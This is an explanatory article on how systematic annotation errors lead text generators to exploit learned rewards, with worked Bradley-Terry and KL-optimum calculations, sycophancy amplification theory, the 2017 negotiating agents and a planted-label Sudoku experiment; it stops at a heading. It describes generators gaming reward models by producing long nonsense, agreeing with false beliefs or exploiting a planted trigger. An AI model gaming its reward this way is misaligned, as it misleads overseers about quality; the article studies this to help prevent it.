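# Systematic annotation errors as a cause of reward exploitation in text generators

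## What a systematic annotation error is

A systematic annotation error is a mistake that annotators make in the same direction each time they rate a recognisable kind of text. Annotators, who may be people or models, rate samples of text for quality, and developers often use these ratings to train text generators such as chatbots, translation systems and summarisers. Training pushes the generator towards text that would earn a high rating, so if annotators overrate one kind of text, the generator can learn to write more of it.

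Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) describe a thought experiment in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. Developers want a model that negotiates well, but annotators carelessly mark every long paragraph as effective. A scoring model fitted to those labels will rate long text highly even where it makes no sense, and a generator trained on the scores will write long nonsense. In their slides for the ACL conference in July 2023, Pang and colleagues added another imagined case, in which annotators mark anything containing the words "according to Wikipedia" as truthful. In both cases, the labels for a group of outputs all err in the same way, and a machine can recognise the group by a marker, such as length or a phrase.

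### From labels to a generator

Training has three steps. Annotators first label a collection of outputs, either by giving each one a score or a yes-or-no verdict, or by choosing the better of two outputs for the same input. Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, a network that takes an input and an output and returns a number. Finally, the generator writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

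Direct ratings lead to an ordinary prediction problem, and the reward can simply be the estimated probability that an annotator would call the output good. For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the reward. The log-odds of preferring A are then r(A) − r(B). Only differences between rewards matter here, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing.

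In the last step, developers usually penalise the generator for moving far from the starting model. Pang and colleagues maximise the average of r(x, y) − β[log π(y|x) − log p₀(y|x)], where x is the input, y the output, π the generator in training and p₀ the model it started from. The KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger β allows less change.

The reward model only estimates the true reward, which is what the designers want. Reward exploitation, also called reward gaming or reward hacking, occurs when training raises the estimate while true quality stagnates or falls. In a talk also titled *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, He He (2023) explains why a small fault in the reward model can grow during training. The reward model learns from a fixed set of texts but has to score outputs that drift with every update to the generator. If it scores a good output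 too low, the generator misses one way of writing well, which developers can often tolerate, but scoring a bad output too high creates a loophole that the optimiser moves towards. A marker that was rare in the labelled texts can then become common in the generator's outputs, which is called amplification.

### Random and systematic error

All annotation contains mistakes, and most of the statistical machinery for handling them assumes that they fall at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual model for comparisons: chance flips each label with the same probability ε, which the guide puts between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real annotation. Suppose that a careful annotator would prefer A to B with probability p. The recorded labels then favour A with probability

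(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

As long as ε is below one half, this quantity is above one half exactly when p is. Random flips move every preference probability towards one half without reversing any preference, so with enough labels a reward model can still recover the right order. If ε is known, a correction to the training objective can subtract the expected effect of the flips.

The careless negotiation annotators make a systematic error. When they compare a rambling long paragraph with a sharp short one, they choose the rambling one nearly every time. The recorded preference rate for the sharp paragraph therefore falls below one half, and more labels from the same annotators only reinforce the error in the reward model.

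A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) compares random and systematic annotation errors. Each output is a list of 20 numbers x, and its true reward is a weighted sum w·x. The simulated human annotator sees the true difference in reward plus new random noise for each pair. The simulated machine annotator applies the wrong weights, w + μv, where v is a fixed direction and μ is the strength of the bias. As the number of pairs grows, a reward model fitted to the human's labels approaches the direction of w, while one fitted to the machine's labels approaches w + μv, so more data does not correct the bias.

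"Systematic" needs a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech, because an annotator can be consistently wrong and do little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a systematic shift in the training ratings left average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean ratings. Replacing half the labels with arbitrary ones lowered accuracy to 0.757. A grader who is too harsh with every output still ranks them correctly, but one who is harsh with one group of outputs and lenient with another can rank them in the wrong order.

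A systematic annotation error affects an identifiable group of cases and pushes judgements in a constant direction. Errors can cluster without being systematic. Annotators make more mistakes when two options are close in quality, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates this by making label flips more likely where the difference is small. These errors cluster on hard cases, but they fall on both sides and favour no marker, and the training methods tested were robust to them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same distinction for errors that stem from the state raters are in when they judge. Those errors push one way, concentrate on certain prompts, and can recur across raters who work under the same conditions. The paper's conclusion that a reward model will probably absorb such a shift rests on argument and on earlier results from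 supervised learning.

Random error also harms reward models. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly swapped labels in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons between chatbot replies, and trained reward models on them. With DeBERTa, a small language model, accuracy stayed above 61% up to a swap rate of 30%, but the average gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected replies halved at about 16%. With Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, the gap halved only at about 33%. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. At that rate the labels carry, on average, no information, so the annotators' preferences cannot explain the correlation. If a reward model favours long replies, that is therefore weak evidence on its own that its annotators favoured them.

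### Why agreement scores miss the difference

Researchers who build labelled data sets usually check them by giving some items to two annotators and computing an agreement statistic. A common one is Cohen's κ, which is 0 when the annotators agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Computational linguists long treated 0.8 as a guarantee of good data and 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) showed that meeting these thresholds guarantees little for machine learning.

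Nobody has the correct labels for real data, so they simulated data for which the correct labels were known. They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five correct labels, and then corrupted the labels as a fallible annotator might. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and tested it on the remaining 1,000, both against the corrupted labels, as one would have to do in practice, and against the correct ones. They repeated this for 200 versions of the annotated data, covering values of κ from 0 to 1, and for eight strengths of the link between feature and label.

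When the simulated annotator erred at random, the network scored better against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. It had not learned the noise, even at very low κ, so some of its right answers were counted as errors in the test. When the annotator instead overused the rarest label, the network looked better than it was at low κ, because it had learned the overuse and the test labels contained it too. With a very strong link between feature and label, this inflation began below a κ of about 0.55. With moderate and strong links, it already appeared at κ values that the field considered tolerable, and with a weak link it could appear even above 0.8.

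The statistic cannot separate the two situations because it measures only the amount of disagreement between annotators, not its form. Reidsma and Carletta give the example of a coder who must decide whether each "Yeah" in a conversation expresses agreement or merely shows that the listener is following. A coder who consistently leans towards one answer may disagree with a colleague no more often than a coder who slips at random, but only the first coder's errors give a learner a pattern to find. As a partial remedy, they suggest taking just the items on which two annotators differ and testing whether the two sets of labels are associated, which they should not be if the disagreement has no pattern. They concede that finding no association proves little, since the test will miss some patterns.

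The error in the negotiation example is even harder to detect. If all the annotators mark all long paragraphs as effective, they never disagree on those paragraphs, and their shared mistake raises κ. Asking the same annotator twice does not help, because a biased annotator will probably repeat the answer. Held-out accuracy, the rate at which a reward model agrees with labels set aside from the same annotation data, has the same weakness because those labels contain the mistake too. The inflated test score that Reidsma and Carletta describe depends only on training and test labels sharing an error, so it can occur with reward models, although they did not study reward models and their simulation had a single feature and a single kind of bias.

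### Three causes of one symptom

When a generator fills its output with a useless feature, mislabelled data may not be the cause. Pang and colleagues distinguish three ways a reward model can come to overrate bad text, and demonstrate each with artificial Sudoku puzzles.

The misannotated group in the negotiation example is one case of systematic annotation error. Pang and colleagues call this "noise-induced" spurious correlation. The name is unfortunate, because co-author He He specifies in her talk that it means systematic misannotation and "not just random noise".

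Another is an accidental correlation in data whose labels are correct. Suppose that every translation containing "united nations" in the annotated set happens to be good, perhaps because of where the developers found their texts. The reward model may then treat the phrase as a sign of quality, and the generator may learn to surround it with gibberish. In a less contrived case he mentions, short answers tend to be more truthful because they assert less, so a reward model can learn to reward brevity from entirely accurate labels.

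The remaining cause is a coverage gap. The labelled data contain no outputs of a certain kind, so the reward model's scores for that kind are arbitrary. For example, developers might fit a reward model to English text and apply it to other languages, or fit it to short texts and apply it to long ones. Some of the arbitrary scores will be high, and training can shift the generator toward the outputs that receive them.

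Imagining a perfectly competent annotator relabeling the original data helps distinguish the causes. Many labels would change in the negotiation example, but none would in the "united nations" example, where the developers would instead need to add bad translations that contain the phrase. With a coverage gap, the data would contain no relevant examples to relabel. Spending money on better annotators therefore fixes only the first of these faults.

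Misannotation is not always easy to distinguish from accidental correlation. Pang and colleagues classify as correlation the case where a badly balanced group of annotators rates certain varieties of a language above others, although the variety has no bearing on quality. But an annotator who marks down sound answers for their dialect is giving wrong labels to an identifiable group, always in the same direction. By the definition used here, that is a systematic annotation error, even if it results from the choice of annotators. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) had earlier divided designers' mistakes into those about the training data, the training process and behaviour outside the training distribution. This scheme is useful for locating a fault within a project, but it puts wrong labels and unlucky samples in the same category.

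### The negotiating agents of 2017

The thought experiment is easily confused with a real case from five years earlier, in which negotiating agents lapsed into nonsense. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations between people over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. They trained a model to imitate these dialogues and then improved it by reinforcement learning. Each agent had private values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and its reward was the number of points it got from the deal. If the two agents reported different deals, both received zero.

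When the researchers updated both agents at once, the language fell apart. Lewis's slides include the line "balls have zero to me to me to me", which continues in that vein for some time. In a statement that the fact-checking site Snopes reproduced, Lewis explained that some early experiments had rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal and had given no credit for good English. (He also denied the popular story that alarmed researchers had shut the project down.)

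The reward came directly from the rules of the game and counted the points correctly; no annotator had labelled the nonsense effective. The reward did not depend on how the agents used language, so it gave them no incentive to keep it intelligible. Pang and colleagues therefore class the case as under-specification, alongside coverage gaps, rather than as misannotation. That category fits slightly loosely, because there was no learned reward model whose data could have had a gap; the omission was in the definition of the reward. The remedy also differed from correcting annotations. Lewis and colleagues kept one agent fixed as an imitator of people and gave the other an update on human dialogue after every four reinforcement learning updates. Facebook, where the team worked, described both measures in the same way.

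The repaired agents still had odd habits, one of which resembles a case of accidental correlation. They often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed their human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such words usually came near the end of the human dialogues, when further bargaining was rare, so the agents had learned that the words help an offer to go through. Although the human dialogues were genuine, the agents had mistaken a sign of agreement for a way to bring it about.

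The strongest agent also tended to repeat its demand in new words, a habit that arose because the simulated partner was less inclined than people to walk away with nothing. The agent reached a deal in 94.4% of dialogues with the simulated partner, but in 57.2% with people. Again, the agent had become good at something other than what its designers wanted, even though no label was wrong.

### Where systematic errors come from

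Annotators can all err in the same direction for ordinary reasons. One is haste, as in the negotiation example, where length is quicker to judge than substance. Missing expertise is probably more troublesome. He argues that annotators may take formal, authoritative, Wikipedia-like answers to be truer than they are, and expects the problem to become more prominent as models improve and tasks become harder to judge. Ambiguous instructions leave each annotator to settle unclear cases by a private rule, as with the coder and the "Yeah", and if several annotators settle on the same rule, their agreement will look like reliability. Shared taste has a similar effect when a project recruits people of similar background, who may prefer the same dialect or tone. The risk is greatest with machine annotators, because developers can have a single model label an entire data set, and any fixed bias in that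 model, like the direction v in the *ABC-Align* simulation, then affects every comparison it makes.

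## Theory of how biased labels change the reward and the generator

### Thirty wrong labels in a thousand

Suppose annotators in the negotiation example rate 1,000 replies, 50 of them long. They mark all 50 long replies as effective, although only 20 are, and they rate the 950 short replies correctly. Thirty labels are wrong, only 3% of the total.

Suppose also that 380 of the short replies are effective. Then 40% of the replies in each group are effective, so length is unrelated to quality. But the annotators label every long reply effective and only 40% of the short ones, so length alone guarantees a good rating.

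A reward model that reproduces the annotators' habit would score 100% on held-out labels from the same annotators. A model that judges every reply correctly would score 97%, because it would disagree with the annotators on 60% of the long replies. Developers who choose by held-out accuracy would therefore choose the biased model. Another 1,000 ratings from the same annotators would add about 30 wrong labels and leave both scores unchanged.

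### A rule in some of the comparisons

Comparisons lead to a similar result through the Bradley-Terry model. Take a long and a short reply that are equally good. In 40% of such comparisons the annotators follow the rule "longer wins". In the other 60% they judge on the merits, which between equals amounts to tossing a coin. The long reply then wins 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. Since the model equates the log-odds of winning with the difference in reward, a reward model that fits these labels has to give the long reply an advantage of

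r(long) − r(short) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

If annotators apply the rule in a fraction f of the comparisons, the gap is ln((1 + f) / (1 − f)), which is roughly 2f when f is small.

A gap of this size can outweigh a real difference in quality. Suppose careful annotators would prefer the short reply with probability q. If 40% of comparisons follow the rule, the short reply wins 0.6q of the recorded comparisons, which is more than half only if q exceeds 5/6. A short reply that careful annotators would choose 80% of the time therefore still gets the lower reward.

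Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of the biased preference more precise. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good replies 70% of the time, when the unbiased rate would be 50%. As comparisons accumulate, the observed rate converges to 70%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points after 100 comparisons and about 0.46 points after 10,000.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* works through a milder case, with values chosen for illustration. If 20% of labels come from annotators whose state raises their preference for a certain kind of reply by 15 percentage points, the overall preference moves from 50% to 53%, and the reward gap is about 0.12. The paper distinguishes this bias from correlated errors, which often accompany it and arise when annotators work in clusters under the same conditions. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators in clusters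 of 200 give only as much precision as 48 independent ones. Correlation makes the estimate less certain, but the three-point shift would remain even if the annotators' errors were independent.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, constructed small adversarial biases in human behaviour that make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. They also found that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the human. The same proportional limit holds for the "longer wins" rule as long as f is small.

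### From the reward to the generator

For a single input, the penalty in the generator's training objective averages out at β times the KL divergence from the starting model p₀. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise.) To find the best generator, define

π*(y) = p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(r(y)/β) over the starting model's outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. If we put this expression for r into the objective, it becomes

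β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the generator, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*, so π* is the optimum. Training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose every long reply earns the same reward and every short reply earns that reward less the gap. Adding up the probabilities in each group shows that training multiplies the odds of a long reply by e^(gap/β). If 20% of the starting model's replies are long, the odds begin at 0.25. With a gap of 0.85 and β = 1, training multiplies these odds by 7/3, which raises the share of long replies to 37%. The table gives the share of long replies at the optimum for several strengths of the rule.

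| Comparisons decided by "longer wins" | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 23% | 27% | 65% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 37% | 58% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 2.20 | 69% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The KL coefficient β matters as much as the annotators do. At β = 0.1, a rule that decides only one comparison in ten makes long replies the majority, and even the three-point shift from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises their share from 20% to 45%. The same β can have different effects in different projects, however. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters.

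Best-of-N sampling leaves the generator unchanged and uses the reward model to pick one of N outputs. Suppose 80% of the generator's replies are short and the reward depends only on length, with long replies scoring higher. The chosen reply is then short only if all N candidates are short, so it is long with probability 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16. The size of the reward gap between long and short replies does not matter here, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. In practice, other features also affect the scores, and a small gap may do little more than decide between replies that would otherwise score about the same.

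Under the same formula, the damage the 30 wrong labels can do depends on what else the reward model can distinguish. If it cannot tell good short replies from bad ones, it gives every short reply the average short-reply rating of 0.4 and every long reply a rating of 1. At β = 0.1, long replies then rise from 5% of the output to about 95%, and the average learned reward rises from 0.43 to 0.97. True quality stays at 40% if the long replies remain as good as they were, but the reward does not maintain their quality, because long nonsense gets the same reward as a long argument.

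Now suppose the reward model judges short replies perfectly and errs only on long ones. Good short replies then earn as much reward as long ones, and they are far more common at the start. At β = 0.1, only about 12% of replies are long, and 93% of all replies are effective. The labels are the same in both cases. Mislabelling a group does the most harm when the group's marker is easy to recognise and real quality is hard to recognise, which is probably usual with length.

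### Why random errors create no gap

If annotators choose at random in 40% of comparisons instead of following the rule, they are as careless as before, but a long reply now beats an equally good short one 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. The reward gap is therefore zero, and the share of long replies stays at 20% for any β.

Random errors weaken the reward for real quality. If careful annotators would prefer the better reply 90% of the time, the correct reward gap between the two replies is ln 9, or about 2.2. Randomly flipping one label in five lowers the recorded preference to 74% and the gap to about 1.05. The generator then improves less than it could, as if the developers had roughly doubled β, but the errors do not push it towards longer replies.

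That holds with unlimited labels. In a finite sample, random labels can produce a reward gap between long and short replies by chance, with a standard error of about 2/√n for n comparisons. With 100 comparisons, a gap of 0.2 is not unusual, and at β = 0.1 it multiplies the odds of a long reply by more than seven. With 10,000 comparisons, the typical gap is 0.02, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2. Collecting more labels therefore corrects this error, but not errors that come from a systematic labeling rule.

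Experiments with random noise broadly agree. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise drawn from the Bradley-Terry model changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The paper hypothesizes that more samples are needed to average out the noise. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models tolerated a good deal of random flipping, which mainly changed how confident their predictions were, as expected from the shrinking gap. With entirely random labels, which leave nothing to learn, accuracy on RewardBench fell to 0.532 in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

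### The covariance theorem

The calculations so far assume that all long replies earn the same reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop that assumption. RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the training described here, and sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. The marker in their analysis is agreement with a false belief, but their mathematics applies to any measurable feature. (They write β for the inverse of the KL coefficient. The formulas below use β as elsewhere in this text, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.)

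Let g be the feature, for instance 1 for a long reply and 0 for a short one. Their main theorem gives the change in its average between the starting model and the optimum:

average of g after − average of g before = Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's outputs. The proof takes one step. Under π*, the average of g equals the starting model's average of g · e^(r/β), divided by Z. Since Z is itself the average of e^(r/β), subtracting the original average of g leaves a covariance over Z. Training thus makes a feature more common exactly when it goes together with high values of e^(r/β) among the outputs that the starting model already produces.

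For a marker that is either present or absent, the change becomes

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the marker's starting frequency, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) among outputs with and without it. In the example with β = 1, if we set the reward of short replies to 0, m₁ is 7/3, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.27. The formula gives an increase of 0.17, which takes long replies from 20% to 37% as before.

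Shapira and colleagues infer from the factor p(1 − p) that a generator confident in its own knowledge, which almost never agrees with a false claim, is effectively safe from amplification. This is true when optimisation is weak, but when it is strong, the exponential can outweigh the small factor. With the same gap of 0.85 and β = 0.1, a marker that starts in one output in a thousand ends up in about 83% of outputs. Only a marker with a starting frequency of exactly zero is safe at every β.

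When β is large, optimisation is weak and e^(r/β) is nearly linear in r. The change in the marker's frequency is then approximately p(1 − p)/β times the difference in average reward between outputs with and without the marker, so the sign of this difference determines whether the marker becomes more or less common.

The theorem takes the reward as given, so it holds whatever caused the reward to be higher for text with the marker. An accidental correlation between length and correct labels would amplify length just as the careless annotators' errors do. We therefore cannot tell from amplification alone whether the labels were wrong, and need a separate argument to connect the reward to the annotators.

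### From annotators to the mean reward gap

For that argument, Shapira and colleagues consider only comparisons in which one output has the marker and the other lacks it. Comparisons between two long replies, or between two short ones, cannot raise long replies as a group above short ones. The authors' mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is the average over all mixed pairs of the log-odds that annotators prefer the output with the marker:

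B = average of ln(P(marked preferred) / P(unmarked preferred)).

In the "longer wins" example, B is 0.85. If a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the annotators' preferences exactly, and there are unlimited labels, B equals the mean reward gap. A positive B then implies that weak optimisation will make the marker more common.

In the case of sycophancy the bias has no fixed political or factual direction. Annotators who prefer agreement will reward one reply for endorsing a user's view and another for endorsing the opposite view of a different user, so a data set that balances both sides of an issue can still teach the reward model that agreement is good. As for why annotators would do this, Shapira and colleagues mention both the appeal of supportive answers and the possibility that annotators share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter, people who rate replies to their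 own prompts should produce more sycophantic reward models than independent annotators do, but the authors offer this as a conjecture and did not test it. (An earlier analysis of human comparisons, which they cite, did find a preference for replies that match the user's beliefs.)

### When a majority preference leaves no gap

Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean reward gap need not be positive even when annotators choose the marked output more often than not, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose that 90% of long replies beat short ones 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Long replies then win 54% of their comparisons with short ones. The typical long replies earn 0.41 more reward than short ones, but the bad ones earn 4.6 less, so the average gap is −0.09.

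This exception protects less than it seems to, because a generator can write more of the typical long replies and fewer of the terrible ones. The covariance theorem accounts for this, unlike the mean gap. In the example, long replies become rarer only if β is above about 10. At β = 1, their share rises from 20% to 25%.

Rare, very high scores can also reverse the drift as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose every long reply earns a reward of 1, while short replies earn 0 except for one in a hundred that earns 3. Long replies have a much higher mean reward, so they become more common under mild optimisation. Once β falls below about 0.45, though, the few excellent short replies dominate the average of e^(r/β), and long replies become rarer than they were at the start. The same arithmetic applies with the groups exchanged, so a marker that looks harmless on average can become dominant under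 strong optimisation because a few outputs with it score extremely well, and a check of average rewards would miss this.

Another exception arises when no single reward scale can represent the annotators' choices. Shapira and colleagues give an example with two agreeing answers, a and b, and two correcting ones, c and d. Annotators prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time, so their preferences form a cycle. The statistic B is about 0.32, in favour of agreement, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives agreeing answers a slightly lower average reward than correcting ones (a gap of −0.07).

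The paper also bounds how much such misfits can reduce the mean gap. If all the true and fitted preference probabilities on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and they differ by ε on average, the mean gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.1 and an average misfit of two percentage points, the bound subtracts 0.22 from B. A bias of 0.85 would still leave a gap of at least 0.63, but the 0.12 from the milder example might leave none.

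### The smallest penalty that stops the drift

If developers cannot correct the labels, they can subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every output with the marker. Shapira and colleagues ask which generator comes closest, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would produce, while using the marker no more often than the starting model did. The answer is unique, and developers can reach it by ordinary training with the penalty

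λ = max(0, β ln(m₁/m₀)).

When every long reply has an advantage of 0.85, the penalty is 0.85 at every β and cancels the gap. In the example with the terrible long replies, the penalty at β = 1 is 0.30, even though the mean gap is negative.

The paper proves this result but does not test it, although others had already tried penalties of this form. The result depends on a reliable detector of the marker, and the paper warns that a generator trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. The condition also suits some markers better than others. Nobody wants a chatbot to agree more often with false beliefs, so banning any increase does no harm there. But some questions deserve longer answers, and a penalty that keeps long answers at their old frequency would block useful changes along with useless ones.

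### A test on public reward models

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, in versions where the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply with "Are you sure?". They generated 128 responses to each prompt, instructing the model to support the user's view in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. Three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses.

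Agreement earned a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the reply. On most prompts, the reward models scored correction higher. The two sets of responses may also have differed in style, since the instruction to support the user probably produced warmer and more assertive text. The paper acknowledges this and did not control for length or sentiment, so tone may explain some of the difference in reward.

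They next divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different generator, which had no instruction to agree or to correct. The share of sycophantic answers rose with N where the gap was positive and fell where it was negative. This match is not surprising, because the same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers, but it does show that a gap measured on staged responses carries over to another model's ordinary ones. After reinforcement learning, that generator was also more sycophantic than before.

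This supports the link from the reward to the generator. The experiment did not examine the labels used to train the three reward models, so it cannot show that annotators' mistakes caused the gaps.

### Why an accurate reward model can train a bad generator

Even if only 3% of a reward model's training labels are wrong, the model may be unreliable on the generator's outputs, because training moves the generator away from the labelled texts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model, and a model can be misspecified even when it fits the observed preferences well.

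Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show that the resulting difference between the learned and true objectives is at most C√L. Here L is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution that supplied its training data, and C measures how far the generator has moved from that distribution. C is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio of each output's probability under the generator to its probability in the training data.

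Applying the bound to the 1,000 replies shows how a small error grows. Let the true reward be 1 for an effective reply and 0 for any other, and suppose the reward model reproduces the annotators' labels exactly. Its mean squared error is then 0.03. If a generator writes only long replies, each long reply becomes 20 times more likely, so C is √20, or about 4.5, and the bound is 0.77. The actual difference is 0.6, because every reply receives the maximum learned reward of 1 but only 40% are effective. The reward model's accuracy about quality therefore falls from 97% on the data that the developers can check to 40% on this generator's output.

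Two details of the bound help distinguish the causes. First, L measures error against the true reward, which nobody observes. Measured against the annotators' own labels, the error in this example is zero, so its product with any finite C is also zero, which is falsely reassuring. Second, Tang and colleagues assume that the generator produces only outputs that the training distribution covers. A coverage gap violates this assumption and makes C infinite, so a perfect score on correctly labelled data guarantees nothing about the missing outputs.

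An upper bound cannot prove that a generator will do badly. However, according to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that limiting a reward model's expected error does not in general guarantee low regret. Regret is how far a generator falls short of the best achievable true reward. The generator that writes only long replies is a small example, since it earns the highest possible learned reward but has a regret of 0.6.

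In a related result, Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on test data cannot always show whether removing a bias from a reward model will improve the generator. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, true reward and test data, but different starting generators. The correction works cleanly in one case and lowers true quality in another. In the other two, it shifts the generator towards a different useless feature, with a net gain in quality in only one of them. Every score computed on the test data is identical in all four cases, even a score that uses the true reward. Developers have to examine what the trained generators write to tell the cases apart.

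Reward-model accuracy is still useful. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models, reports that its scores strongly predict performance in best-of-N sampling. A possible reason is that best-of-N can make no output more than N times as likely as before. For N = 16, the corresponding C, measured from the starting generator, is at most about 2.9, which limits how much errors can grow. For reinforcement learning, the paper reports that performance also depended on whether the reward model and the generator descended from the same base model. However, the benchmark has its own labels, so a high score on it is better evidence than a high score on held-out labels from the annotators who made the mistake.

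Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank every output correctly and still train a generator arbitrarily slowly if its scores for the generator's outputs are too close together. A less accurate reward model with more widely spaced scores can therefore improve the generator more over a limited period of training.

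Not every annotation error does harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified generator trained by exact gradient steps on a single input. Mediocre outputs that are common at the start can hold this generator back for an arbitrarily long time, so annotators who unfairly mark them down may speed up progress. Errors on outputs that are very unlikely at the start have almost no effect over a fixed period of training, but how unlikely the outputs must be depends on the length of that period, and the limit on their starting probability shrinks exponentially with time. This qualifies the earlier calculation in which a marker rose from one in a thousand to 83%, because that figure describes the optimum, which actual training may take very long to approach.

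### What the calculations assume

The reward gap equals the annotators' bias only if labels are unlimited and the reward model can give any score to any output. A real reward model is a network that has to generalize across many inputs. It may extend a preference for length to questions where annotators did not show it, or it may weaken the preference. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that such approximations could change the predicted amplification.

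The shares of long replies in the table also apply to a generator at the exact optimum. Developers stop training long before they could be sure of reaching it, and the generator's architecture limits which distributions it can represent. The direction of drift is therefore a safer prediction than a figure such as 99.9%.

The formula for the optimum also holds only if Z is finite. Z is infinite for every β if the learned reward has a heavy upper tail, meaning that extreme scores become rare more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a KL penalty does not protect against errors with such tails. The "longer wins" rule does not produce a heavy tail as long as annotators decide some comparisons by quality, because the advantage it gives to long replies is then finite. A large enough β can therefore keep the share of long replies close to its initial value.

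## Experiments with labelling errors planted on purpose

### Five hundred wrong labels in a million

If the theory is right, a few labels that are all wrong in the same way can redirect a generator while the reward model still looks accurate. Pang and colleagues tested this by planting such errors. They used Sudoku as a stand-in for text because, unlike with essays or translations, a simple program can check whether a grid is valid and the experimenter can decide exactly which features go with a high rating.

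A valid Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and no row, column or 3×3 block contains the same digit twice. Pang and colleagues wrote each grid out row by row as a string of digits. The generator received the first 36 to 80 digits and had to write the rest.

The reward model was trained on 1,000,000 labelled grids, half marked valid and half marked invalid. Of those marked valid, 500 were actually invalid. These 500 were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. This setup imitates annotators who mislabel one small, recognisable group, such as sentences on a rare topic.

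The resulting reward model matched 99.3% of the held-out labels. The problem could hardly have shown up in that figure, since a held-out set of 50,000 grids would contain only about 25 mislabelled ones. When Pang and colleagues tested the reward model on 1,000 new grids that were complete but invalid and ended in 7, it accepted every one. It rejected another 1,000 that ended in 7 but had too few digits, probably because the training data included 100,000 truncated grids with correct labels.

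A generator trained only to imitate the grids marked valid, including the 500 wrong ones, completed 74.7% of its puzzles correctly. Only one in a thousand of its examples ended in 7, so training on them did little to favour that ending. Reinforcement learning, starting from an imitation-trained model, raised the average reward above 0.8, but about 85% of outputs ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A second run with a slightly different training algorithm gave similar results.

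The formula for the optimum does not predict such a collapse. Valid grids earn a reward close to 1, as do complete grids ending in 7, and roughly three-quarters of the starting generator's outputs were valid. If its samples during training were about that good, reaching the optimum would have multiplied the odds of a final 7 by at most about 1.3, but the odds rose more than 5,000-fold. Training must have settled somewhere other than the optimum, probably because a very small network can learn to produce one final digit more easily than it can learn to complete a grid. The theory predicts the direction of drift, but the size of the damage depended on how the generator searched for reward.

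### The same failure with correct labels

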